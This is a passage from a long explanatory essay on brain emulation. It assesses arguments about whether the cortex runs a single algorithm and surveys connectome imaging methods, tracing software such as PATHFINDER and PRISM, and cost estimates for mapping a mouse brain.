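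Myers has a stronger argument against the "million lines of code". How long a set of instructions has to be depends on what will follow it, and the genome's instructions are for living cells. A cell already contains the machinery that reads genes and builds proteins, and the laws of chemistry do the rest without further instructions. A computer would need a program for all of this too, and would then have to simulate the growth of billions of cells. Programmers would much prefer to skip the growth and set up the newborn brain's circuits directly, but they can't work out how long that program would be from the length of the genome. In 2010, as Myers pointed out, nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The AI system AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020, but biologists still need experiments to find out most of what a protein does among thousands of others.

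The limit is also too loose to distinguish one algorithm from many. If Kurzweil's several hundred regions number 250, his 25 million bytes would allow 100,000 bytes for each. At his ratio of bytes to lines of code, that is 4,000 lines, enough to describe a fairly elaborate special-purpose device. In his reply to Myers, Kurzweil also argued from repetition, describing the cortex, like the cerebellum, as a single module repeated about a billion times.

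Myers answered that each of the cortex's main neurons is unique, and that the differences matter. They certainly matter to someone who wants to copy a particular brain. But Myers also wrote that the genome does not specify them. If he is right, they must arise through growth and learning, and a researcher who wants the brain's general principles would need to know only the rules that produce the differences.

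The argument from evolution has a similar weakness. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, perhaps 300,000 generations. If that was too short to add much specialised circuitry, as Bostrom believed, simple changes to a few basic parameters may account for the difference between the two species. One such change might be an inborn drive to learn about abstract relations. The lack of this drive could also explain why whales and dolphins, some of which have larger cortices than people, have no comparable language.

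This is plausible, but it limits only what evolved after humans split from other apes. Their common ancestor already had a brain produced by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If that brain was full of special-purpose circuits, humans inherited them, however small the later changes were.

### Many building blocks

Marcus and colleagues suggested that the cortex is more like a microprocessor, which has different basic instructions that programs combine in many ways. Their companion paper lists ten kinds of computation, with guesses about where each takes place. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, motor areas in putting movements in order, and the prefrontal cortex in holding information in mind.

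One item on the list is variable binding, which means attaching a value to a placeholder, as when a listener works out that "dog" is the subject of a sentence. She can do this with almost any noun, including one she has just learned. It is not obvious how a circuit built to recognise familiar patterns would do this. Marcus and colleagues describe four possible mechanisms. In one, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address, specifying which other part of the brain to read from or write to. In another, the neurons for "dog" and the neurons for "subject" fire in the same rhythm. Marcus and colleagues called the whole list a preliminary guess, and nobody knew which of the mechanisms, if any, the brain uses.

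The evidence that cortical areas differ is better. Marcus and colleagues collected these comparisons between primary sensory cortex, mostly visual, and the frontal cortex:

| Feature | Primary sensory areas | Frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons | About 75% contain the protein parvalbumin | The largest group, about 45%, contains a different protein, calretinin |
| Contact points (spines) on each main neuron | Fewer | Up to 23 times as many |
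| Connections back and forth between nearby neurons | Less likely | More likely |
| Excitatory synapses in rapid use | Mostly weaken | Some strengthen |
| Activity | Follows the stimulus closely | Tends to outlast it |

Motor cortex largely lacks the usual fourth layer, and its strongest local connections run down from the upper layers to the lower ones, whereas those in sensory areas mostly run upwards.

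Larger surveys of cell types have since produced mixed evidence. In 2018 scientists at the Allen Institute in Seattle measured which genes were active in nearly 24,000 individual cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex, one visual and one motor, and sorted the cells into 133 types. Nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, as a common circuit would suggest, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one, which suggests that circuits differ between areas. However, excitatory neurons also send the long fibres that connect an area to the rest of the brain, so some of their differences may concern where a cell sends its output and have little to do with the local computation.

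Most of the differences in the table are also differences of degree. More connections back and forth, and synapses that strengthen with use, could let a circuit stay active longer. The frontal cortex might therefore use the same circuit as the sensory cortex with different settings, or it might use something else entirely. To find out, researchers would need to compare detailed wiring from several areas and have some idea of what each area computes.

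Part of Marcus and colleagues' argument in 2014 was that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial networks, had made little headway with reasoning or understanding language. Language models now do a great deal of both, and most of them consist of one basic block repeated dozens of times, with training producing the differences between the copies. A uniform design can therefore do much more than Marcus and colleagues expected. This is better evidence that a compact algorithm for intelligence exists than that the cortex uses one, because evolution may have reached the same abilities by a less tidy route.

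### The parts outside the cortex

A complete account of the cortex would leave out most of the brain's neurons. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, whose repeated circuit is simpler than the cortex's and quite different. Marcus and colleagues also stress the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The basal ganglia and the thalamus together probably control which cortical areas exchange information at a given moment, and a person needs that control to carry out a task in steps. Bostrom himself noted that people who lose the hippocampus, which works with the cortex to store memories, can no longer learn new facts, and that no other region takes over.

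An animal also needs goals to guide its learning. The hypothalamus and other structures below the cortex handle much of hunger, fear and pain. *BI 221 Ann Kennedy*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast with a theoretical neuroscientist, describes these structures as a fairly open field for theorists, who have mostly worked on the cortex. The structures may be complex. A 2023 atlas of the whole mouse brain divides its cells into more than 5,000 groups by gene activity. The lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex.

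So the cortex could run a single learning procedure while a large collection of inborn drives determines what it learns. This would make it harder to build an artificial person with human interests and feelings. It matters less to an AI developer, who can set a system's goals another way, as long as human intelligence does not depend on a particular drive, such as the drive to learn about abstract relations that Bostrom describes.

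### How much brain each view requires

If Mountcastle was right, a cubic millimetre of cortex might contain the whole circuit. That is less than a millionth of a human brain, and the sample could come from a mouse. Researchers would have to understand one circuit, along with its exchanges with the thalamus, and then find its learning rule, which a single structural scan does not show.

The rewiring experiments support a weaker version of the one-algorithm claim, in which the sensory areas share a circuit but other areas may not. Researchers would then also need to scan blocks from motor and frontal cortex. A mouse brain might no longer be enough, because studies cited in the companion paper by Marcus and colleagues found that the pattern of gene activity in the frontal lobe became markedly more complex during human evolution.

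Even if every region has its own circuit, the amount of tissue is still manageable. One cubic millimetre from each of 250 regions is 250 cubic millimetres, about half a mouse brain. Small blocks would cut through the long fibres that connect the regions, so researchers would also need a coarser map of the whole brain to show how the pieces fit together.

The number of circuits to understand rises much more steeply, from one to as many as 250. It might be nearer ten if the regions reuse a common set of building blocks, but researchers would first have to recognise those blocks. Dean (2017) argued in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation* that even with measurements of every neuron in a brain, researchers would still have to make sense of the data. He called for a theory at a level between single cells and behaviour, much as engineers describe a computer by its digital operations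 rather than by the voltage in every transistor.

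## What present instruments can resolve

Researchers have to image cortex finely enough to see which cells connect, whether they need one cubic millimetre or several hundred. The second premise also requires them to cover enough tissue at that resolution, which is harder.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people who make connectomes usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres so that they can follow the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope is far too coarse for this, because light waves spread as they pass through a lens and blur together any two points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Along the line of sight, the limit is about 550 nanometres. These limits are resolutions, the smallest separations at which two points can be told apart, and microscopists normally choose voxels about half that size.

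### Electron microscopy

Electrons have a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so an electron beam can show much finer detail. Electron microscopes resolved details smaller than ten nanometres in the 1930s and smaller than two nanometres in 1944. Biologists used them to confirm in 1956 that neurons meet at synapses, and had used them to map the roundworm's nervous system by 1986. So resolution has not been the main obstacle to scanning a brain in dead tissue since about the time AI research began.

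To prepare a sample, technicians fix it, soak it in osmium or another heavy metal, and harden it in resin. The metal collects in the fatty membranes around and inside cells and makes them stand out. Electrons penetrate tissue by a few hundred nanometres at most, so a three-dimensional image requires a fresh surface every few tens of nanometres. The method a laboratory uses to expose each surface determines how deep each voxel is.

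The oldest method is to cut the block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass an electron beam through each one. The images are very sharp in the plane of the section, but they don't show how deep within it a feature lies. A second method uses a diamond knife inside the microscope to shave off 25 to 100 nanometres at a time and images the surface that remains. An ion beam gives the finest depth resolution because it removes only 5 to 20 nanometres at a time, so voxels can be equally small in every direction. The knife and the ion beam both destroy the tissue as they go. Some laboratories instead cut the whole series of sections first and keep them on tape or a silicon wafer, so they can return to an interesting spot later.

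Electron microscope images show every cell in a block of tissue, including blood vessels and the support cells called glia. They also show the packets of transmitter on the sending side of a synapse and a dark patch of protein on the receiving side. However, they show few molecules, and it is hard to recover gap junctions from them, because these direct electrical connections between cells are only about 2 nanometres across. Even so, nearly every connectome at synaptic resolution comes from an electron microscope.

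### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges the specimen rather than changing the microscope. Technicians soak fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel that swells in water, like the absorbent filling of a nappy. They attach the tissue's proteins to the gel, loosen what holds the tissue together, and add water. As the gel swells, the proteins move apart but keep roughly the same arrangement. After a 16-fold expansion, two proteins that started 50 nanometres apart are 800 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary microscope to separate them.

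The first version of expansion microscopy, from 2015, reached a resolution of about 70 nanometres. A later recipe called X10 expanded tissue about 11-fold in a single step, for an estimated resolution of 25 nanometres, although the swollen gel was mechanically weak, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy*. By 2022 another group had resolved features of about 15 nanometres. None of these methods produced a connectome. Following every fibre of a neuron through dense tissue takes good contrast and tissue that has kept its shape, as well as high resolution.

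Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, described LICONN, the first method to meet all these conditions. They expanded slices of mouse brain about fourfold in a gel, held them at that size with a second gel that doesn't swell, and expanded them again in a third. Each side grew about 16-fold in total, and the volume some 3,700-fold. They then stained all the proteins and imaged the slices with a standard type of microscope. Dividing the microscope's resolution by the expansion gives an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, with voxels of about 10 × 10 × 25 nanometres.

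Tavakoli and colleagues tested whether people could trace neurons in these images, using mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein. Two tracers followed 37 stretches of axon without seeing the green signal, then agreed on a path for each. Checked against the green signal, their paths contained one error in a total of 0.88 millimetres. In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers found 259 of 289 spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit. This accuracy is good enough for mapping the local wiring of a small block. But an axon can run for centimetres, so about one error per millimetre would leave many errors to correct in a larger block.

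LICONN's main advantage is that it can also show specific molecules. Antibodies carrying dyes attach to a chosen protein, and the dye appears in the same image as the wiring. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled one protein found at excitatory synapses and another at inhibitory ones, and counted about 90 per cent excitatory and 10 per cent inhibitory inputs along 11 dendrites. Researchers using an electron microscope usually have to infer a synapse's type from its appearance and position. The team also labelled a calcium channel, a receptor for the transmitter glutamate, and a protein that forms gap junctions between glia.

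Labelling each extra protein requires another colour or another round of staining. To save time, the team trained a neural network to predict where two synaptic proteins lie from the general protein stain alone. It located excitatory synapses with a score of 0.92, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The method can't work for a molecule that leaves no visible trace in the stain, and the team did not try it for inhibitory synapses, which look less distinctive. Another group has labelled more than 20 proteins in one mouse specimen by staining it repeatedly.

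Expansion also has drawbacks. The heat and chemicals that loosen the tissue destroy some of the sites where antibodies would attach. The expansion factor varied by about a tenth between samples, so the original lengths can be estimated only approximately. The technique is also new, and the largest block in the 2025 paper was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, although imaging it took only six and a half hours.

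### X-rays without slicing

X-rays pass through millimetres or even centimetres of tissue, so in principle a laboratory could image a whole block without cutting it and risking the loss of a slice. The best images come from synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce extremely intense X-rays. But the beam damages the sample, and the dose rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so seeing detail five times finer takes 625 times as much radiation.

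In *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (2025), Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues made mouse brain tissue survive more X-ray radiation. They cooled the samples to below −178 °C and replaced the usual resin, which disintegrated under the beam, with one developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft. The samples still warped slightly during the scan, so they accounted for the warping in the calculation that turns X-ray patterns into a three-dimensional image. They reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in every direction. Afterwards they examined the same samples in an electron microscope and found the membranes intact.

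The researchers also used electron microscopy to check how well people could identify synapses in the X-ray images. For a sample scanned at a lower dose, with a resolution of about 50 nanometres, annotators judged whether small cubes of tissue in the X-ray images each contained a synapse. They found 65 per cent of the cubes that did, and were right 80 per cent of the time when they reported one. Accuracy tended to be better in the 38-nanometre scan, but that scan contained few synapses to test. Software tracing the fibres still split or wrongly joined some of the thinner ones.

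The sample scanned at 38 nanometres measured about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres, smaller than many single neurons' cell bodies. Bosch and colleagues cite theoretical estimates that their resin is tough enough for scanning a whole mouse brain at better than 20 nanometres. But simple scaling from their best scan suggests that going from 38 to 20 nanometres would take about 13 times the dose, roughly three times what they showed the tissue can withstand. Better stains, colder samples or better software might make up the difference. To cover larger areas soon, they suggest cutting the brain into slabs 10 to 50 micrometres thick. This would give up part of the advantage of X-rays but still require several hundred times fewer cuts than electron microscopy.

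*Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (2025) found that the two methods gave similar contrast and resolution on the same piece of stained brain. The researchers expect newer synchrotrons, with better optics and detectors, to scale up both methods by orders of magnitude. For now, X-ray imaging is the least mature of the three approaches, and laboratories must compete for time at a few large facilities.

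| Method in preserved tissue | Typical detail | Molecules | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Voxels of about 5 to 20 nm across; depth of 5 to 100 nm | Very few | Source of nearly all connectomes |
| Expansion with light (LICONN) | Voxels of about 10 × 10 × 25 nm | Selected proteins | Dense wiring traced in small blocks |
| X-ray tomography | Resolution of 38 nm in all directions | Very few | Synapses found in microscopic samples |

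### Magnets and the living human brain

None of these methods could work on a living person. The best X-ray scan delivered more than two billion grays of radiation, and a whole-body dose of about five grays is usually fatal. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the most detailed method in general use for whole living human brains. For functional MRI, Zanichelli and colleagues give a voxel width of 0.56 millimetres for a specially built 7-tesla scanner and slightly under 0.5 millimetres for Iseult, an 11.7-tesla scanner in France. Anatomical scans can be somewhat finer, with voxels of around a quarter of a millimetre in the best cases.

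Even these advanced functional scans average over hundreds to thousands of neurons in each voxel. Much smaller voxels are unlikely, mainly because of the physics of the signal. The scanner picks up a faint radio signal from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Halving a voxel's width leaves an eighth as much water and therefore an eighth of the signal, while the noise stays about the same. Repeating the measurement improves clarity only with the square root of the number of repeats, so restoring the original clarity takes 64 times as long. At this rate, a one-hour scan at 0.5 millimetres would take almost two years at 0.1 millimetres and nearly two million years at 10 micrometres, the width of a cell body.

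A stronger magnet increases the signal, but going from 7 to 11.7 teslas only roughly doubles it. Head movements of a millimetre also spoil a functional scan, and the brain pulses with every heartbeat. Below a few micrometres, water molecules drift too far during the measurement to give a sharp image.

Functional MRI is also limited because it measures oxygen in the blood rather than the firing of neurons. After a burst of activity, blood flow takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, long enough for a listener to hear more than 20 words. The increase also spreads beyond the cells that were active. Even a perfect scanner would record this delay and spread, because both occur in the blood flow itself.

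### Twenty-five doublings

These records make it easy to test Kurzweil's claim that the resolution of noninvasive scanners doubles every year. Suppose the best voxel was 1 millimetre wide in 2001, the fine end of his range for functional MRI, and that resolution then doubled 25 times by 2026.

| What doubles each year | Improvement in width | Voxel width in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution along a line | 34 million times | 0.03 nanometres |
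| Number of voxels in a given volume | about 320 times | 3 micrometres |
| (Best functional MRI in practice) | about 2 times | just under 0.5 millimetres |

The first reading is absurd, since 0.03 nanometres is smaller than any atom. The second is fairer because Kurzweil wrote of resolution per unit of volume, but the voxel width it predicts is still wrong by a factor of about 160. Going from 1 to 0.5 millimetres multiplies the number of voxels in a given volume by eight, or three doublings in 25 years. Using the best anatomical scans instead would give six doublings.

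Even at that rate, reaching 10-nanometre voxels would take about 50 doublings, until around 2051, and noninvasive scanners would first have to overcome the limits on signal and time described above.

Electron microscopes have had fine enough resolution throughout the period, and their recent progress has been in speed, so their history doesn't support the claim either. A forecaster who plots "brain scanning resolution" as a single curve combines instruments whose resolution has long been adequate with others whose resolution may never be.

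### Light in living animals

Experimenters have to open the skull to observe the activity of single neurons. Electrodes time each spike to within a millisecond, but only for neurons close to the implant, usually a few hundred to a few thousand at once. Microscopes can follow many more neurons at once.

In calcium imaging, an animal's neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a cell as it fires. The glow outlasts the spike. With one widely used version of the protein, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to rise halfway and 150 to fade halfway, so the signals from rapid spikes overlap. Newer versions respond in a few milliseconds but still take about 40 to fade. The images resolve details of about half a micrometre to one micrometre, enough to see a cell and its dendrites.

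Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can image. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy reaches about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopy reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres with infrared light that excites the fluorescent protein only when two photons arrive together, which happens mostly at the point of focus. Three-photon microscopy reaches about 1.3 millimetres, but it is slower and heats the brain more. This is deep enough to reach the hippocampus in a mouse, but not the bottom of the cortex in a person. The method also requires genetic changes to the neurons.

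Voltage imaging replaces the calcium sensor with one that responds to the voltage across the cell's membrane. It captures individual spikes and smaller voltage changes that don't trigger one. But the membrane is thin, so it holds little dye, and the sensor's brightness changes by only 2 to 50 per cent, while a calcium sensor's can change more than tenfold. Experimenters compensate with stronger light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes. They have recorded tens of thousands of neurons at close to the speed of spikes in larval zebrafish, which are nearly transparent. Covering a whole mammalian brain would need sensors that are orders of magnitude brighter and longer-lasting.

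Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution, let alone resolved their individual spikes. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons at roughly one frame a second.

For decades, the number of neurons that experimenters could record at once doubled about every five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which recordings gather data, which depends on both the number of neurons and the recording speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Going from a million neurons to a mouse's 70 million would take another six doublings, or 15 years at that faster rate. But most of the remaining neurons lie deeper than the light can reach, so there is no good reason to extrapolate that far.

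### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil proposed solving the problem of depth by putting the scanner inside the brain. In MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), he told an interviewer that blood-cell-sized robots were already feasible in every respect "except for the size and the cost". Technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 along each dimension every decade, so he expected the robots to be feasible within 30 years.

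Over three decades, that rate gives a factor of about 176, so a robot 8 micrometres wide in 2030 would correspond to one about 1.4 millimetres wide in 2000. Nobody had built a robot of that size that could steer through blood vessels, detect a neuron firing and join a wireless network, so there was no working device to shrink. A smaller robot also has less room for a power source, has to use a shorter antenna, and must avoid blocking the capillary.

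The nearest thing to such a robot in 2026 is neural dust, tiny implants that are powered and read by an ultrasound beam from outside the body. When a nearby nerve fires, it changes how the implant reflects the ultrasound. Engineers demonstrated this in the nerves and muscles of rodents in 2016, with recordings comparable to those from wired electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues think the implants could shrink to between 50 and 100 micrometres, but that is roughly ten times the width of a capillary, so they would have to sit in the tissue. Nobody has worked out how to deliver huge numbers of them there or separate their echoes. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that no foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse, but they name neural dust as the one speculative exception.

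### Measuring one living person

"Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, starts from the gap between what computers can simulate and what instruments can measure. A digital twin brain is a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new data from that person. According to the University of Warwick's press release, *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, Ruohan Zhang and her co-authors propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale". It ranks how faithful a twin can be by the resolution of the available measurements, how completely they cover the brain, and how often researchers can repeat them, rather than by the number of simulated neurons.

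Fudan University researchers based their 86-billion-neuron simulation on MRI voxels 3 millimetres on a side. At the human brain's average density, each voxel represents more than 1.6 million neurons. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the review classes current systems of this kind as partial counterparts of a brain. They reproduce some of its structure or activity but do not track how it changes.

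Zhang and her co-authors do not expect a single instrument to fill the gap, so they recommend combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits over larger ones, and MRI of the whole brain to fit the model to the individual. This is sensible for medicine, where a model may be useful if it predicts how one patient will respond to a treatment. But the combination does not recover that patient's synapses, because the statistical maps describe what is typical and MRI is too coarse to correct them cell by cell.

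These limits are less serious for someone looking for the brain's algorithm, because the wiring can be mapped in a dead animal. Experimenters may not have to watch a whole living brain even to find the learning rule. A two-photon microscope can image the same dendrites in a living mouse repeatedly over weeks, and if the rule is the same throughout the cortex, a small and shallow sample could be enough.

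## From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Electron microscopes can show every synapse in a piece of dead tissue, so the second premise now depends on how much tissue laboratories can image and trace. The two largest pieces of mammalian brain with published maps at that resolution are each about one cubic millimetre, half the size of a grain of rice. One comes from a mouse's visual cortex and the other from a human cortex.

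The mouse sample is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, though some estimates run to 1.4 million. The human sample is therefore about 0.00008 per cent of the whole, or slightly less than one part in a million.

### Finished flies and unfinished mammals

The table lists the main maps. The counts for the 2024 fly brain come from Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain*, and those for the male fly come from MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* and Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) describes the newest fly map. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* gives the figures for the MICrONS project's mouse sample.

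| Date | Animal and tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, nervous system | 302 | about 5,000 (chemical) | Traced by hand |
| 2024 | Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | 50 million | Complete, 33 person-years |
| 2024 | Human cortex, 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | about 150 million | A small sample of neurons |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex, about 1 mm³ | part of about 200,000 cells | 523 million | About 1,500 neurons |
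| 2025 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 125 million | Complete, 44 person-years |
| 2026 | Female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | – | Complete |
| In progress | Larval zebrafish, brain | about 100,000 | No final count | Under way |

Synapse counts depend partly on the software that finds them, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 200,000 cells in the mouse sample include glia and other cells, although Superinteressante describes them all as neurons.

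The mammalian samples contain more synapses than any fly, but their maps are much less complete. People have corrected only about 1,500 of the mouse neurons. Many axons in the block come from cells outside it, so even perfect tracing would not show where those inputs begin.

Most of the progress in 2026 was in flies. The male fly map, first released in October 2025, appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, three months after the second female map appeared in *Nature*. Biologists can now compare individuals and sexes. Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain mapping at Google, expect a fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain next, which would be the first for a whole vertebrate brain.

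### Splits and merges

Once software has lined up the images, it has to identify which voxels belong to the same cell. One of Google's programs starts from one point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches the cell's apparent edge. Other programs estimate whether a membrane lies between each pair of neighbouring voxels, then use those estimates to group the voxels. Both methods produce many fragments, which the software tries to join into whole neurons.

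The software that traces neurons makes two kinds of mistake. In a split error, one neuron ends up in two pieces, often because a slice is damaged or an axon becomes very thin. Every synapse beyond the break is missing from that neuron's list of connections. In a merge error, two neurons that touch become one, and the map shows connections that don't exist. A merged object can merge with a third neuron, so one mistake can spoil a large part of the map. Programmers can set the software to join fragments less readily, which reduces merges but leaves more splits for people to repair.

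Errors increase with the length of fibre, and mammalian neurons are long. The two complete fly maps with labour figures in the table took about half an hour of human work per neuron, assuming a person-year of 2,000 hours. For the mouse sample, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report over a million manual corrections to about 1,500 neurons, or nearly 700 each, in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. The British research charity Wellcome estimated in its 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics* that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or almost three hours for each of 70 million neurons.

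This is why proofreading accounts for most of the cost. Microscopes can run day and night, but a person has to judge each doubtful junction. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total for a mouse, but the figures it adapts from Wellcome give a share of 86 to 95 per cent. Those figures are $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing the images by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

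Repairing every split may not be worthwhile. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons in the male fly map. This saved about four person-years of work, but raised the share of connections assigned to a known neuron by only 1.3 percentage points. In another test on the same fly, the method would have captured 90 per cent of the value of an existing proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. Someone looking for the general pattern of a circuit could probably leave the remaining splits unrepaired, but nobody knows how many missing connections would be too many for a copy of a particular brain.

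### PATHFINDER

Since 2025 the largest measured saving has come from PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google. It finds fragments of neurons, works out possible ways to join them, and scores how much each resulting shape resembles a real neuron. It rejects a join that would give an axon an implausible shape, even if the images at that point appear to support it.

In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best previous software. They calculated that this would let people proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

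In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons puts proofreading speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. A second calculation gives a similar total. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial axon shapes, which experts could not tell from real ones, reduced errors by 4.4 per cent. It equates this reduction with 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. If 4.4 per cent of the work is 157 person-years, the total is about 3,600.

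So the saving is about 28-fold compared with Wellcome's 100,000 person-years. The 84-fold figure apparently starts from a more pessimistic estimate, of around 300,000.

The figure for a whole brain is an extrapolation from the error rate measured in a small block. Axons soon leave a block that size, so the test gives little evidence about following one for centimetres, through many more slices, some of them torn or missing. According to Payne and colleagues, nobody has traced neurons through as much as one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. The mouse sample measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres, and damaged slices divided it into separate chunks. Mapping a whole mouse brain would require succeeding with about 500 such blocks and joining them together.

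### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by labelling them before imaging. Its system, PRISM, uses 18 artificial proteins that spread throughout a cell, and 18 harmless viruses that each carry the gene for one of the proteins. Experimenters inject a mixture of the viruses into a living mouse's brain, where each neuron picks up a random few, usually three to six. They then preserve the brain, expand slices of it about fivefold, and stain for a few proteins at a time over seven rounds. The combination of proteins in a fragment of axon works as a barcode for the cell it belongs to.

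Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations. In a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus, 80 per cent of the cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. The software used the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons, then rejoined fragments whose barcodes matched. Together these steps let it follow a neuron eight times as far without an error. It could also use matching barcodes to pick up a neuron on the far side of a gap, which should help when slices are lost.

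The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the viruses, and a complete map would need almost every neuron to do so. E11 Bio measured that gain against the same kind of light-microscope image without barcodes, whereas PATHFINDER's tenfold gain was for electron-microscope images, so the two factors can't simply be multiplied. PRISM's voxels, at 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres, were also coarser than most mappers want for the thinnest axons.

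A whole mouse brain would need more barcodes. Using 33 proteins would give 8.6 billion combinations, enough for about 99 per cent of a mouse's neurons to have a unique barcode if all combinations were equally common. But each protein appeared in only about a fifth of the cells, which makes some combinations more common than others, so more neurons would share a barcode. Fewer proteins might still be enough if the software only has to match fragments that lie close together, because two neurons at opposite ends of the brain could then safely share a barcode.

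The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres, a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. In 2024 Payne planned to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year, and to have a complete mouse connectome within five years. If the volume grew tenfold each year from the pilot's publication in October 2025, it would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030.

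### Storing the images

At 10 nanometres per voxel, a line one millimetre long crosses 100,000 voxels, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵. At one byte per voxel, that is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. The real samples took slightly more, 1.6 petabytes for the mouse and 1.4 for the human, according to Marini (2024) in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*.

Scanning a whole mouse brain would produce about 500 petabytes of data. A human brain scan would have about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels and produce slightly over a zettabyte, which is a million petabytes. Google Research also estimates up to a zettabyte, which it considers beyond existing technology.

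Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in commercial cloud storage would cost more than a billion dollars. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so storing its images at the same price would cost about $2.4 trillion. He suggests compressing the images as they arrive and keeping a smaller representation. A list of every synapse's target would take far less space than the images, under half a petabyte.

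But if a laboratory discards the images and researchers later discover that the software did not record an important feature of a synapse's shape, the laboratory would have to scan another brain.

### Two prices for a mouse

Wellcome's 2023 estimate assumed electron microscopy and extensive human labour. In Schons's summary, 20 microscopes would run for about five years at a cost of 200 to 300 million dollars. Proofreading would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the same estimate to 15 years and 10 billion dollars. Schons now thinks that about 100 million dollars and five years could be enough.

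Payne changed three assumptions. Light microscopes and expanded tissue would replace electron microscopes, protein barcodes would make neurons easier to follow, and PATHFINDER would do most of the proofreading. He expects the change of microscope to cut the cost of imaging to about a tenth, or 20 to 30 million dollars. That would leave perhaps 70 million for everything else.

PATHFINDER alone would not bring the price down that far. Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year of proofreading costs 70,000 to 210,000 dollars, so 3,600 person-years would cost 250 to 760 million. To reach 50 million, barcodes or better software would have to cut the remaining labour by another factor of 5 to 15. That isn't absurd given the gains in the pilot study, but those gains would have to hold in combination, on light-microscope images, and across a whole brain.

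No published test comes close to that. LICONN, the expansion method that reaches the necessary resolution, has covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and PRISM about a hundredth. PATHFINDER's order-of-magnitude improvement came from electron microscopy, which Schons's plan would replace. His estimate is better understood as an engineering target than as a price quote.

Past prices also give reason for caution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from 16,500 dollars for the original worm to about 100 dollars for recent zebrafish projects. That is a 165-fold fall in nearly 40 years, or a halving about every five years. Schons's mouse would cost about 1.40 dollars per neuron, another 70-fold fall, even though a mouse neuron is much larger than a fish larva's.

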